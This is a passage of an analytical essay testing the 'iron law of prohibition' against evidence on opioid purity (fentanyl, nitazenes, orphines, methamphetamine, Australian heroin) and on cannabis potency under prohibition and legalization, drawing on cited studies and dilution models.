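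Not all the economists who studied OxyContin treat fentanyl as a continuation of the shift from pills to heroin. Ethan Lieber, who co-wrote the study that dated the heroin increase, told Axios in *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) that fentanyl's arrival at the end of 2013 was "a separate event". The heroin increase presumably created more customers for fentanyl. That makes the loss of prescription pills an indirect cause of some fentanyl deaths, but not a reason for smugglers to choose fentanyl over heroin.

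### Growth rates and deaths after seizures

Peterson and Wood (2023), in the article *The Opioids of the Masses*, claim statistical support for the iron law by comparing trends in enforcement with trends in overdose deaths. They report that the weight of heroin seized each year grew by about 321 percent from 2008 to 2017 and that DEA heroin arrests grew by about 145 percent from 2007 to 2017. Deaths from synthetic opioids also rose sharply, which Peterson and Wood take as confirmation of the law.

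Second-year undergraduates wrote the article, which appeared in their own college's law and policy journal. That doesn't make it wrong, but its design is too weak to support its conclusion. It compares growth rates without a regression, a control group or any attempt to show whether enforcement rose before the drugs changed. Seizures are a poor measure of enforcement because they also rise when there is more heroin to find. Deaths don't measure potency well either, since they also depend on how many people use a drug and whether they know what they are taking.

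At least one of the article's figures must be wrong. It reports that the rate of synthetic opioid deaths grew by 580 percent a year from 2012 through 2017, which would have multiplied the rate more than 14,000 times. The 580 percent probably refers to the whole period. Even with that corrected, the argument would have the same weakness as Thornton's comparison of drug budgets with marijuana potency.

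Studies of drug seizures are much more careful, but they address a different question, which is whether overdoses rise after police seize drugs. Kral and colleagues matched more than 2,600 drug seizures in San Francisco from 2020 to 2023 with 1,833 opioid deaths. Within 100 meters of a seizure, the risk of a fatal opioid overdose was 74 percent higher over the following day and 27 percent higher over the following week. A study in Indianapolis found a similar increase that lasted three weeks.

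The likely explanation is that people who lose a dealer they know start to go into withdrawal, buy in a hurry from a stranger and misjudge the dose. This can happen even if the stranger's drugs are no stronger on average, because one unexpectedly strong packet can kill. Someone who has gone without opioids for a few days can also die from a dose that used to be safe.

These studies therefore don't test the iron law, because they measure deaths and the law is about how concentrated drugs become. San Francisco police don't test everything they seize, so Kral and colleagues couldn't compare what the police took with what killed people nearby. A week is far too short for traffickers to respond to a seizure by developing or importing a more compact product. And a rise in potency over several years wouldn't show up as a cluster of deaths around one street corner.

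There is some doubt about the effect itself, because police make seizures where dealing is busiest and overdoses are most common. The study's model adjusts for neighborhood deprivation and the clustering of overdoses, but a surge in dealing could still bring both police and deaths to the same block. If the effect is real, it is an important argument against using seizures to save lives, whether or not seizures make drugs stronger.

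The strength of unregulated opioids can also vary for reasons other than enforcement. In *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents*, Tobias, Tu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 7,884 opioid samples that people in Vancouver brought in for testing between 2018 and 2022. The monthly median fentanyl content ranged from 4.5 to 13.7 percent. The researchers call fentanyl's replacement of heroin a prime example of the iron law, though their study doesn't test that claim. To explain shorter-term changes, they point to availability, differences between sellers and changes in demand.

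### Nitazenes and orphines

The latest opioids give enforcement a clearer role than fentanyl does, but they may owe their spread to gaps in the law rather than to their strength. Nitazenes are a family of synthetic opioids that appeared in growing numbers after China banned fentanyl drugs as a class in 2019. China banned ten of the most common ones in 2024 and the whole family in July 2025, and several other countries also restricted them. Orphines, another family, then began to spread. Moens (2026), in *Beyond Nitazenes*, collected figures from American forensic laboratories, which show the two families moving in opposite directions:

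| Laboratory reports | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitazenes in Ohio | 761 | 188 |
| Nitazenes in Florida | 190 | 85 |
| Orphines in the whole United States | 17 | 165 |

Nationally, nitazene reports rose steadily from 2020 to 2024, then fell by almost half in 2025. Local measures may have contributed to the drop, but experts told Moens that China's bans played a big part.

Orphines replaced only a small part of the nitazenes that disappeared, at least in the first year. Reports of nitazenes fell by 678 in Ohio and Florida alone, while reports of orphines rose by 148 in the entire country. These are counts of samples rather than doses, and laboratories may be slow to recognize a new drug, so the true rise was probably larger. Orphines have continued to spread. By November 2026, they had been involved in 71 deaths in Tennessee and hundreds more elsewhere in the United States and in Europe.

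Orphines aren't clearly stronger than the drugs they replaced, the nitazenes that China had just banned. Cychlorphine, the orphine behind many of the Tennessee deaths, is about ten times as potent as fentanyl, but nitazenes range from roughly the strength of fentanyl to more than ten times as strong. Comparing orphines only with fentanyl leaves out this overlap and makes potency appear to climb steadily.

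Fentanyl is already so potent that a stronger drug would save very little space. If a dose of fentanyl is two milligrams, a 20-gram letter holds 10,000 doses, and it would hold 100,000 doses of a drug ten times as strong. Both letters would go through the mail equally well, so the stronger drug would be little easier to hide, although it might still be cheaper per dose.

Legal status explains the timing better. American laboratories first detected an orphine in 2019, but orphines remained rare for the five years in which nitazenes were spreading. They began to spread widely only when Chinese manufacturers could no longer make nitazenes legally. Newer orphines may be stronger than the first ones, which could also have helped them spread. Bryce Pardo, a researcher at the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, told Moens that producers want to make quick money "without breaking the law."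 The European Union Drugs Agency lists limited regulation as one possible reason for the spread of orphines, along with their low costs and high potency.

This is still an effect of enforcement, but it differs from the one Cowan described. A manufacturer who wants to avoid a ban needs a drug that isn't on the list. The drug has to be strong enough to sell, but it doesn't have to be stronger than the last one.

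Xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl, shows that legal status can matter a great deal even when a drug isn't more compact. In 2022 the average street opioid sample in Philadelphia was 30 to 40 percent xylazine and only about 2 to 10 percent fentanyl. Xylazine is cheap and legal for use in animals, and some users say it brings back qualities of heroin that fentanyl lacks. Edward Sisco, a chemist who tests street drugs for the US government, told Undark that if lawmakers banned xylazine, suppliers might look for another veterinary sedative. He had already found one, medetomidine, in a small percentage of samples.

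Legal status can't fully explain these shifts. Heroin and fentanyl were both illegal in the United States when they spread, and fentanyl still causes by far the most overdose deaths there despite bans in China and North America. Nitazenes and orphines have so far added to the fentanyl market rather than replaced it. Traffickers can evidently keep selling a banned drug if it is cheap enough and they can make it somewhere else.

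China banned orphines as a class in October 2026, which allows a test of the two explanations. Reuter sees no particular reason to expect the market to settle down. If manufacturers are mainly avoiding the law, the next family of opioids should be one that China hasn't banned, and it could be weaker than cychlorphine. If the iron law explains the changes, the next family should be stronger than cychlorphine.

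## When does enforcement make drugs weaker?

While nitazenes and orphines were spreading, ordinary fentanyl in the United States was getting weaker. Fentanyl powder seized by American authorities averaged about 25 percent purity in 2023 and about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Some researchers blame a shortage that began with Chinese controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. If they are right, enforcement made a banned drug weaker, the opposite of what the iron law predicts. Purity also fell during the American methamphetamine shortage of 1995 and the Australian heroin shortage of 2001.

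### Why dealers dilute instead of raising prices

When a drug is scarce, dealers can dilute it instead of raising the price, because buyers learn how strong it is only after paying. Galenianos, Pacula and Persico (2009), in *A Search-Theoretic Model of the Retail Market for Illicit Drugs*, examined small purchases by undercover agents and found that about 10 percent of the heroin was at most 2 percent pure. The agents paid an average of $53 for this nearly worthless heroin and $57 for the rest.

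In the model, published in 2012, dealers sell real heroin because it brings repeat business. A dealer who sells a worthless bag keeps the whole payment but loses the customer, while a dealer who sells a good one earns less each time but sells more often.

Let m be the amount a buyer spends on each purchase, c the dealer's cost for a gram of pure drug, and N the average number of purchases a satisfied customer makes before the relationship ends. A dealer who puts q grams of pure drug in each bag earns N(m − cq) from that customer, and a cheat earns m. Competition for customers pushes the best dealers to the point where both strategies pay equally well, so the most pure drug that anyone puts in a bag is

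q = (m/c)(1 − 1/N)

Suppose that buyers spend $20 at a time, a pure gram costs dealers $100, and a satisfied customer buys five times. The best bag then holds 0.16 grams of pure drug. If a shortage doubles the dealers' cost to $200 a gram, the best bag holds only 0.08 grams. It still sells for $20, so the customer pays twice as much per pure gram.

The model assumes that buyers spend a fixed sum, so it doesn't really explain why dealers avoid raising prices. It also treats a weaker bag and a smaller bag as the same. Both simplifications are fairly realistic. Most crack sales are for round sums such as $50 or $100, according to *A Structural Model of the Retail Market for Illicit Drugs* (Galenianos and Gavazza, 2017). And a buyer can more easily see that a bag is small than that it is weak.

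Street policing could have the opposite effect from a rise in wholesale costs. Galenianos and Gavazza fitted a similar model to 2,321 undercover purchases of crack and estimated that cutting sellers' penalties by 15 percent would lower average quality by 13 percent. In the model, lighter penalties lead more people to sell drugs, so buyers meet new dealers more often. Buyers then stay with each dealer for less time, and dealers gain less from keeping them happy. By the same reasoning, tougher penalties might make crack purer.

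Cowan predicted this result, but here it comes from customer loyalty rather than bulk. It is also a simulation result, and the two models differ on the effect of penalties. In the earlier one, longer sentences leave quality unchanged or reduce it, depending on whether the sentences increase with the size of a dealer's business. The 2017 model also implies that hidden dilution makes illegal drugs weaker on the whole. In that model, average purity would rise by about 20 percent if buyers could check it before paying, as they might in a legal market.

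Galenianos, Pacula and Persico suggest exploiting this weakness by giving shorter sentences to dealers who sell diluted drugs. They wrote that American sentencing ignored purity, but methamphetamine is at least one exception. In testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), Caulkins explained that it takes ten times as much of a methamphetamine mixture as of pure methamphetamine to trigger the same sentence. He argued that today's market doesn't justify basing sentences on pure weight. But sentencing by pure weight does give dealers a reason to dilute, while sentencing by gross weight doesn't.

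### Methamphetamine in 1995

The clearest case of enforcement lowering purity is an American crackdown on methamphetamine precursors in mid-1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55 percent. Dealers evidently both raised prices and diluted the drug, so dilution doesn't always replace a price increase.

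The change was sudden and large and came right after a specific government action, so it is much better evidence than a comparison of two long trends. According to Pollack's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, the main precursor was ephedrine and the data came from California.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity nearly did within eighteen. Pollack says producers had too many ways to get around the controls. Purity didn't clearly exceed its old level, but at 90 percent it had little room to go higher.

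Later controls on ingredients had less effect. Many American states restricted over-the-counter medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that these laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36 percent but found no change in consumption. Perhaps the laboratories that closed were small and larger producers replaced their output. Dealers don't need to dilute a drug unless enforcement reduces the total supply.

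Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds that tighter precursor rules in the 2000s reduced methamphetamine supply for some months, but the drug then became more available and more potent. The rules may have pushed producers toward better methods, which would be a slow version of the iron law. But purity would also have risen if producers had simply expanded production.

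### Heroin in Australia in 2001

In January 2001, heroin suddenly became scarce throughout Australia. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that the shortage was worst in New South Wales, the state with the largest market. The price rose there, street purity fell dramatically, and overdose deaths soon dropped. *Examining the Long-Term Effects of the 2001 Australian Heroin Shortage* (Moore and Schnepel, 2017) cites an estimate that the price of a pure gram rose by more than 700 percent in less than six months. Part of that rise reflects dilution, which raises the price of a pure gram even if the price of a bag stays the same.

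Heroin stayed weak for longer than methamphetamine had. *Using intervention time series analyses to assess the effects of imperfectly identifiable natural events* reports that even after regular users could easily find heroin again, it was more expensive and significantly less pure than in the 1990s. Users also spent less on it, according to *Supply control and harm reduction*, which combined a survey of 165 heroin users in south-western Sydney with health and police records. The dilution model holds spending constant, so it does not account for this drop in spending.

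The role of enforcement is less certain here than in the methamphetamine case. An official study, *The causes, course and consequences of the heroin shortage in Australia*, concluded that police work and market conditions had probably both contributed to the shortage. The normal level of supply is also unclear. *Identification and quantification of change in Australian illicit drug markets* describes an argument by Dietze and Fitzgerald that there was a glut in the late 1990s and that the shortage returned supply to its earlier level. If so, heroin may have been unusually pure before 2001 rather than unusually weak afterward.

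The studies describe many users moving to cocaine and methamphetamine rather than to a stronger opioid. In New South Wales, police incidents for possessing or using cocaine had risen by 207 percent two months after the shortage began and returned to their previous level after about six months, according to *Was an increase in cocaine use among injecting drug users in New South Wales, Australia, accompanied by an increase in violent crime?* The eight-year study of individual users found that this substitution at first offset the gains from fewer overdoses, and that crime, including homicide, also rose. In Estonia, by contrast, fentanyl replaced heroin during a shortage at about the same time.

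### Fentanyl since 2023

American deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold over 15 years, to 76,000 in 2023, then fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Vangelov and colleagues, including Humphreys, Caulkins and Reuter, argue that a fentanyl shortage helped cause the fall.

*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes several signs of scarcity that researchers combined. Average powder purity peaked at about 25 percent in early 2023 and dropped to about 11 percent by the end of 2024. Fentanyl seizures fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. On Reddit, complaints of a fentanyl "drought" began to climb in July 2023 and became so common that moderators temporarily banned them.

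Vangelov and colleagues then used Canada to work out where the shortage began. Most American fentanyl arrives ready-made from Mexico, while Canadian traffickers import precursors and make the drug themselves. Both supply chains depend on chemicals from China. Tougher policing at the Mexican border or a war between Mexican cartels should not have affected the Canadian market. But opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and Canadian dealers started replacing fentanyl with fentanyl analogs, close chemical relatives, as they might if fentanyl were scarce.

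In *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, a statement from CISSM, a University of Maryland research center, Caulkins points out that the two countries had very different drug policies. That makes it harder to attribute the improvement to anything either government did at home.

The comparison is good evidence of a shared cause, but weaker evidence that the cause was China. Other changes, such as recovery from the pandemic, also affected both countries, though Petrova says that their timing doesn't fit. The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to cooperate on drug enforcement can't have started the shortage, because it came in November 2023, four months after the complaints on Reddit began. Earlier Chinese action might have. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the article calls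 Chinese controls "one plausible explanation" and describes conclusions about Chinese policy as "inherently speculative".

### Whether fentanyl really became weaker

The most detailed criticism concerns the link between purity and deaths. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly purity figures from a DEA chart with deaths in four regions. In its data, purity doubled from 12.8 percent in July 2022 to 25.8 percent in September 2023, so it was still high after deaths had begun to fall nationally. Over the same period, the monthly rate of fentanyl deaths fell by 45 percent in the Midwest, 20 percent in the Northeast and 15 percent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 percent.

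By September 2024, purity had dropped to 11.2 percent, only slightly below its July 2022 level. But compared with July 2022, the death rate was 41 percent lower in the West and 72 percent lower in the Midwest, with the other regions in between. If the purity figures are even roughly right, something other than purity must explain much of the drop in deaths. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest possibilities including fewer new users, wider distribution of the overdose antidote naloxone, and a shift from injecting to smoking.

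They also show that a shared trend is weak evidence of causation. The original study reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but the correlation between inflation and deaths over the same years was 0.63. When they removed the trends and compared only unexpected monthly changes, purity had a statistically significant relationship with deaths in the Northeast and Midwest while purity and deaths were both falling, but in no region while purity was rising. Each of these tests used only 12 or 15 months of data, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

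The iron law is about the strength of drugs, not the number of deaths, so whether purity really fell matters more here. In 2023, the DEA's testing shifted toward seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. The 25 percent peak and the later drop may therefore both be partly artifacts of this shift. As in Australia, the years before the shortage may be a poor baseline.

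Evidence from a methadone clinic in Chicago avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what police seize. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) covers urine tests from 339 people entering treatment. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were about 54 percent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 percent lower in 2025. Concentrations of morphine, which the body produces from heroin, didn't change, so these patients weren't simply taking less of every opioid. The data come from only one clinic, and some patients may have used smaller amounts of fentanyl. Still, fentanyl probably did get weaker, though perhaps by less than the DEA figures suggest.

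Filter objects that weaker fentanyl doesn't necessarily mean a smaller supply, since dealers may be selling as many pills and bags as before with less fentanyl in each. That is true, but selling the same number of bags at half the purity takes half as much fentanyl, and a shortage of precursors would force dealers to do that. Filter also notes that people who post on Reddit don't represent all users, but it treats their posts as the main evidence for a reduced supply and overlooks the fall in seizures and the comparison with Canada.

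Producers may also have weakened fentanyl on purpose. Giangrande and Swartz mention reports that organizations in Mexico tightened control over production to attract less police attention and stabilize prices in a saturated market. In that case, enforcement would have made the drug weaker without a shortage of precursors, but this wouldn't explain what happened in Canada.

Jeffrey Singer, in a Cato Institute post, accepts that a supply shock may have contributed to the fall in deaths but thinks that Vangelov and colleagues exaggerate China's role. Producers can buy precursors in India or Myanmar, or switch to opioids that need different ingredients, so Singer expects any shortage to be temporary. The methamphetamine case supports this. But the fentanyl shortage seems to have lasted longer than the methamphetamine shortage, since concentrations in the Chicago tests were still falling in 2025.

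Singer also cites a forthcoming paper by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who suggest that the surge of overdoses during the pandemic left fewer people at high risk. That could explain a fall in deaths, but not why fentanyl became weaker. Singer concludes that no good evidence supports giving tougher enforcement much credit. But if Chinese controls caused even part of the shortage, enforcement deserves some credit.

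### Why smugglers carry bulky pills

Smuggled fentanyl pills raise a different problem for the iron law, because traffickers carry filler across the border that they could have added afterward. According to figures Caulkins gave Undark, the pills contain 59 kilograms of filler for each kilogram of fentanyl.

One reason may be that carrying extra weight costs little. Manhattan Institute's *Fentanyl at the Gates* cites a 2014 study in which drug couriers earned a median of $1,300 a trip, while each pure kilogram of opioids traditionally brought in about $750,000 at retail. If a courier carries five kilograms of pills, moving 60 kilograms takes 12 trips and costs $15,600 in wages, or about 2 percent of that revenue. A kilogram of fentanyl should bring in more than $750,000, since it holds more doses than a kilogram of heroin. The estimate leaves out lost shipments and everyone else's pay, but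 it suggests that traffickers would save little by pressing the pills in the United States.

Pressing pills in Mexico also has advantages that could outweigh the extra bulk. Traffickers don't have to run pill presses within reach of American police. Finished pills are also harder to dilute than powder, because someone would have to crush them, add filler and press them again. Where buyers can't check purity, a pill that later dealers can't easily weaken may be worth more. If so, traffickers accept the extra bulk partly because dealers dilute powder so freely, but this explanation is not established.

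### Weaker on the street but purer in transit

Galenianos and Gavazza write that dealers dilute drugs mainly at the retail level, because pure drugs are more efficient to transport. A crackdown can therefore make a drug purer in transit and weaker on the street at the same time. Fentanyl pills are an exception to this common pattern of retail dilution.

In the example of the $20 bag, suppose smuggling accounts for $40 of the $100 a pure gram costs a dealer. If better interdiction doubles the smuggling cost, the dealer's cost rises to $140, and the best bag holds about 0.11 grams instead of 0.16. The smuggler has more reason to carry the drug undiluted, as the freight argument predicts, but users get less of it for their money. They get something stronger only if a different drug replaces it and dealers can't dilute the new drug, as with spirits, or don't dilute it enough, as can happen with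 fentanyl.

Controls on precursors raise costs differently, by limiting how much of a drug producers can make. That limit applies however the drug is transported, so it doesn't give traffickers a direct reason to prefer compact drugs. The controls may also be harder to get around than seizures. Caulkins told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that when traffickers lose a large shipment, "they can usually just replace it." They can't do that if they have run out of ingredients. But CISSM notes that few countries can enforce precursor controls on a large scale.

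Precursor controls could still favor potency if they limit the weight of ingredients producers can get, because producers would then have a reason to make whatever drug yields the most doses per kilogram of ingredients. This is the freight argument applied to precursors instead of the finished drug. On this reasoning, a fentanyl shortage should eventually lead producers to stronger opioids, as long as they can get suitable ingredients and know how to use them.

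### Carfentanil's return

Producers may have turned to carfentanil, which is far stronger than fentanyl, because fentanyl was scarce. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported in December 2024 that American overdose deaths involving carfentanil had risen from 29 in the first half of 2023 to 238 in the first half of 2024. Scarcity is consistent with the fact that fentanyl purity was falling by the end of that period, and with the similar move to analogs in Canada.

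This is not strong evidence that the shortage was the cause. Carfentanil was already turning up in more overdoses in British Columbia in 2021, well before the shortage. More frequent testing could also explain some of the increase in the United States. Bans haven't always made the drug more common, either. China banned carfentanil in 2017, and Filter notes that American overdose deaths dipped slightly the next year before rising again in 2019.

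Carfentanil also didn't come close to replacing the missing fentanyl in those first months. The 238 deaths were about 1 percent of the opioid deaths the United States would have had over the same months at its average 2024 rate. Giangrande and Swartz cite CDC figures showing that total opioid deaths fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, and incomplete figures for 2025 show a further fall to 39,931. A stronger substitute could still spread if the shortage continues, but none had reversed the fall in deaths through 2025.

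## Why has cannabis grown stronger both under bans and under legalization?

Fentanyl became stronger and then weaker within a few years, but the potency of American cannabis (its percentage of THC by weight) has risen for most of the past half-century, first under a national ban and then in licensed shops. Supporters of the iron law cite the rise under the ban, and critics cite the rise under legalization.

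### Thornton's budget test

The original evidence for the law is a test in Thornton's 1991 book, which showed that the federal drug enforcement budget and average marijuana potency both rose from 1973 to 1984. Henderson criticized the book's alcohol data but accepted its evidence that marijuana became more potent as enforcement increased. Earleywine and Loflin made a similar argument in *Curious Consequences of Cannabis Prohibition* (2013), using arrests instead of budgets.

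These invented figures show how misleading a shared upward trend can be:

| Year | Enforcement budget | THC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1.0% |
| 2 | $120 million | 1.1% |
| 3 | $130 million | 1.3% |
| 4 | $150 million | 1.4% |
| 5 | $160 million | 1.6% |

The correlation between budget and potency is 0.97 out of a possible 1. But potency rose by 0.2 points in the years when the budget grew by $10 million and by only 0.1 points when it grew by $20 million, so if anything, potency grew more slowly when the budget grew faster. Comparing yearly changes would be a better test, but Thornton's twelve years of data provide only eleven.

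Enforcement spending kept growing long after 1984. The DEA's annual budget rose from $74.9 million in 1973 to more than $2 billion by 2011, according to *Keep Off the Grass* (Boettke, Coyne and Hall, 2013).

Thornton's series also ends just as potency stops rising. *Potency trends of delta9-THC and other cannabinoids in confiscated marijuana from 1980-1997* (2000) reports that the THC content of seized marijuana rose from less than 1.5 percent in 1980 to about 3.3 percent in 1983 and 1984, then stayed around 3 percent until 1992. Meanwhile the drug war intensified. Boettke and colleagues put drug arrests at almost a million a year by the end of the 1980s, up from 376,000 or 581,000 in 1980 (they give both figures).

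A defender could reply that marijuana arrests were stable in the 1980s, so growers had no new reason to make their product stronger. The reply is fair, but it also undermines the original test, which used the budget for all drugs.

### What seized cannabis can show

The start of the series is even less reliable than the end. Most American potency figures come from a University of Mississippi laboratory that tests seized cannabis, and Thornton's probably did too. The laboratory's director said that average THC rose from 0.5 percent in 1974 to 3.5 percent in 1984. *American Marijuana Potency*, an unpublished speech by Morgan, a pharmacologist at the City University of New York, explains why the 1974 figure is too low.

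The laboratory tested only 114 samples in 1974, none of them grown in the United States. About half were compressed bricks from Mexico, which averaged 0.40 percent THC. The 0.5 percent figure is also an average weighted by seizure size, and the larger seizures tended to be bricks. The unweighted average is about 1 percent, which would roughly halve the sevenfold increase.

Many samples were also old or badly stored. THC slowly breaks down into cannabinol, and the 1974 samples contained 0.49 percent cannabinol, compared with about 0.02 percent in fresh plants. If all of that had once been THC, the original plants would have contained about 1.5 percent THC. PharmChem, a California laboratory that tested samples people sent in anonymously, found an average of 1.62 percent THC in 1973 and a usual range of 2 to 5 percent in 1975. People who mail their drugs to a laboratory aren't typical buyers,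 but these results make it hard to believe that ordinary American marijuana was as weak as the Mexican bricks.

Morgan agreed that bans usually make drugs more potent, but thought cannabis was an exception because the plant's genes limit how much THC it can produce. Later figures show that this was wrong, or at least that the limit was much higher than Morgan supposed:

| Year | THC in seized cannabis |
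|---|---|
| 1980 | below 1.5% |
| 1984 | about 3.3% |
| 1992 | 3.1% |
| 1997 | 4.2% |
| 2014 | about 12% |
| DEA report of 2024 | 16% |

The 2014 figure comes from *Changes in Cannabis Potency Over the Last 2 Decades (1995-2014)* and the last from MJBizDaily's *Average THC potency of illicit marijuana flower is 16%, DEA says* (2024). The rise is too large to be explained by poor sampling, but the details are uncertain. The DEA described 16 percent as a 29 percent increase since 2021, which implies about 12 percent that year. Yet Thornton's Mises Wire article cites government data showing more than 17 percent in 2017. The figures probably cover different mixtures of products, since illegal cannabis is unlikely to have lost more than a quarter of its strength in four years and then regained most of it.

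Average potency depends partly on which types of cannabis are sold, because some are much stronger than others. Sinsemilla, the seedless flowers of female plants kept away from males, averaged 7.17 percent THC in 1985, while ordinary commercial marijuana averaged 2.84 percent, according to Drug War Distortions. If sinsemilla's share of the market had risen from 5 to 50 percent, average potency would have gone from about 3.1 to 5 percent without either type getting stronger. Both types did get stronger, with sinsemilla averaging 9.03 percent and commercial marijuana 4.72 percent by 2001.

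If smugglers wanted to save space, sinsemilla should have been more common among imports than among plants grown in the United States. But Drug Policy Facts' *THC Potency of Tested Cannabis* shows that in 1985 it made up about 5 percent of domestic samples and less than 2 percent of imported ones. A year later, it was about 2 percent of both. Ordinary imported marijuana was stronger than ordinary domestic marijuana in both years, as we would expect if smugglers were saving space. But the domestic samples came from crops that police were eradicating, and some of those plants may not have been ripe.

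Enforcement could also have favored strong cannabis by driving growers indoors, where space is scarce. Morgan quotes press reports from the 1980s that describe growers breeding smaller, more potent plants for indoor use. Morgan doubted that the growers had achieved much, but the idea is plausible and would support the moderate version of the law. Indoor growing has little to do with smuggling, though, and legal growers have their own reasons to get more THC from each square foot.

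### Potency after legalization

Thornton (1998), in *Potency of Illegal Drugs*, predicted that legalization would reverse the rise in potency. Caulkins and Humphreys report that within a few years of legalization, the flower (dried buds people smoke) in licensed shops averaged above 20 percent in labeled potency, and new products made from cannabis extracts averaged close to 70 percent. Before 2000, seized cannabis had never averaged more than 5 percent.

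Like Thornton's, the comparison is flawed because it contrasts an earlier period with a later one. Potency was already rising quickly before recreational shops opened in the first states, and it might have kept rising without them.

Sevigny, Pacula and Heaton (2014), in *The Effects of Medical Marijuana Laws on Potency*, dealt with this problem by comparing states. Using 39,157 samples that police seized between 1990 and 2010, they compared the change in potency in states that legalized medical marijuana with the change over the same years in other states. This removes any trend the whole country shared. Potency rose by an extra half a percentage point after legalization, which could have been chance. In states that allowed dispensaries, the shops that sell medical marijuana, the extra rise was about one point and statistically significant.

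The increase came mostly from sinsemilla taking a larger share of the market. The study doesn't explain this shift, but the work involved suggests a reason. Someone has to find and remove the male plants at the right time, and growers at the Mississippi project reported needing one full-time worker for every 24 plants. That much labor is easier to justify if the police are unlikely to destroy the crop.

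One point is small compared with the national rise over those two decades, so medical marijuana laws can't explain most of it. The samples also came from police, who may have changed what they seized once some growers were legal. Still, the study is much better evidence than simply comparing places. NEJM Journal Watch describes an analysis in which seized cannabis contained 61 percent more THC in states with legal medical use. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of legalization. Those states may already have had stronger cannabis, and more states had legalized by the later years, when potency was higher everywhere.

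Legal cannabis also seems to be stronger than illegal cannabis. Labels overstate the difference, because buyers look for high THC numbers and growers can choose which laboratory tests their product. MJBizDaily cites a Colorado study in which labels inflated THC by 23 to 35 percent. But blind tests of Colorado products found an average of about 21 percent THC in flower and 71 percent in concentrates, according to SciTechDaily. The flower average is still well above the DEA's 16 percent for illegal flower, though the seized samples may have lost some THC in storage.

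### Illegal competition and old habits

In a January 2024 post for Econlib, Henderson argued that cannabis isn't yet legal in the way most goods are. He said taxes and regulations make legal cannabis so expensive that illegal sellers still dominate, and their product stays strong. California, for example, charged a tax of $9.65 an ounce plus 27 percent of the wholesale price. Local taxes brought the total to an estimated 35 to 50 percent of the retail price.

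This could explain why illegal cannabis remains strong, but not why legal cannabis is stronger. A reader also pointed out that Michigan charged a flat 10 percent excise tax and that legal shops there seemed to have largely displaced illegal dealers. Henderson agreed that Michigan was a good test and that the theory implied somewhat lower potency there. But in the retail data in *Tracking Potency* (Laferla, 2025), typical Michigan flower was about 27 percent THC in July 2025, the same as in California and above the 25 percent typical of American markets generally. Michigan was also one of the states where potency had grown notably.

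In Mises Wire's *Some Conservatives Still Pine for the Good Ol’ Days of Cannabis Prohibition*, Thornton asks whether the evidence from legal shops violates the iron law and answers, "Not really." One reason he gives is that customers learned to judge cannabis by its potency when it was illegal. Habits may matter, but Americans went back to beer within a few years of the repeal of Prohibition, and there has been no comparable return to weak cannabis since Colorado and Washington voted to legalize it in 2012.

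Thornton also argues, more convincingly, that some people prefer strong cannabis because they can smoke less of it and so inhale less smoke. Beer drinkers enjoy the drink itself, so a weaker drink can be worth more to them than a strong one, but few cannabis users want extra leaf to burn. If that is right, buyers will often favor strong cannabis whether or not it is legal, and alcohol is a poor guide to what to expect from legalizing cannabis.

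Thornton also suggests counting hemp products, which contain almost no THC. If that market were as large as the cannabis market, the average potency of what consumers buy would be halved. But this method lowers the average even when cannabis itself is no weaker, just as counting lemonade would lower the average strength of alcoholic drinks.

### Did legal potency level off?

In 2020, Thornton expected the potency of legal cannabis to fall, or at least to stop rising as it had under the ban. The later article says nobody should be surprised if average potency increases, so the 2020 forecast is the one to check.

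It was partly right for flower. Laferla reports that potency stayed flat or grew modestly in Oregon, Nevada and Massachusetts between the start of 2023 and July 2025. In California, labeled potency fell from 30 percent or more to about 27 percent. Potency rose notably in newer markets such as New Jersey, Missouri and New York.

A longer series suggests that potency may not have leveled off even in Oregon, one of the older legal markets. *Oregon Cannabis Testing Data* (2026), which compiles the state's testing records, reports that the median potency of flower rose from 21.5 percent in 2019 to 26.3 percent in the first half of 2025, an increase of more than a fifth.

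Changes in testing may account for some of these trends. California changed its rules for laboratories, and average potency dropped by 7 percent in the first three months of 2024. New Jersey's regulator began investigating the state's laboratories in 2025 because potency had risen so fast, according to MJBizDaily's *New Jersey marijuana regulators launch lab fraud probe after THC spike* (2025). In Oregon, the median measured potency of flower ranged from 19 to 25 percent across the 20 busiest laboratories, though they didn't all test crops from the same growers.

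Flower may also be approaching a natural limit, which some sources put at around 35 percent THC. A plateau near that limit wouldn't support Thornton, who expected weaker products to regain a price advantage. Typical flower is still well below that limit, so changing tastes could explain part of the slowdown.

The forecast is less accurate once other products are included. *Potency, Product Testing, and Market Competition in Commercialized Cannabis Markets* (Kilmer, Midgette and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 800 million California transactions from 2019 to 2024. Customers moved toward stronger types of product, and each type also became stronger. The median vape product was labeled above 85 percent THC. Inflated test results explain some of the high labeled potency, but not the shift from flower to vapes.

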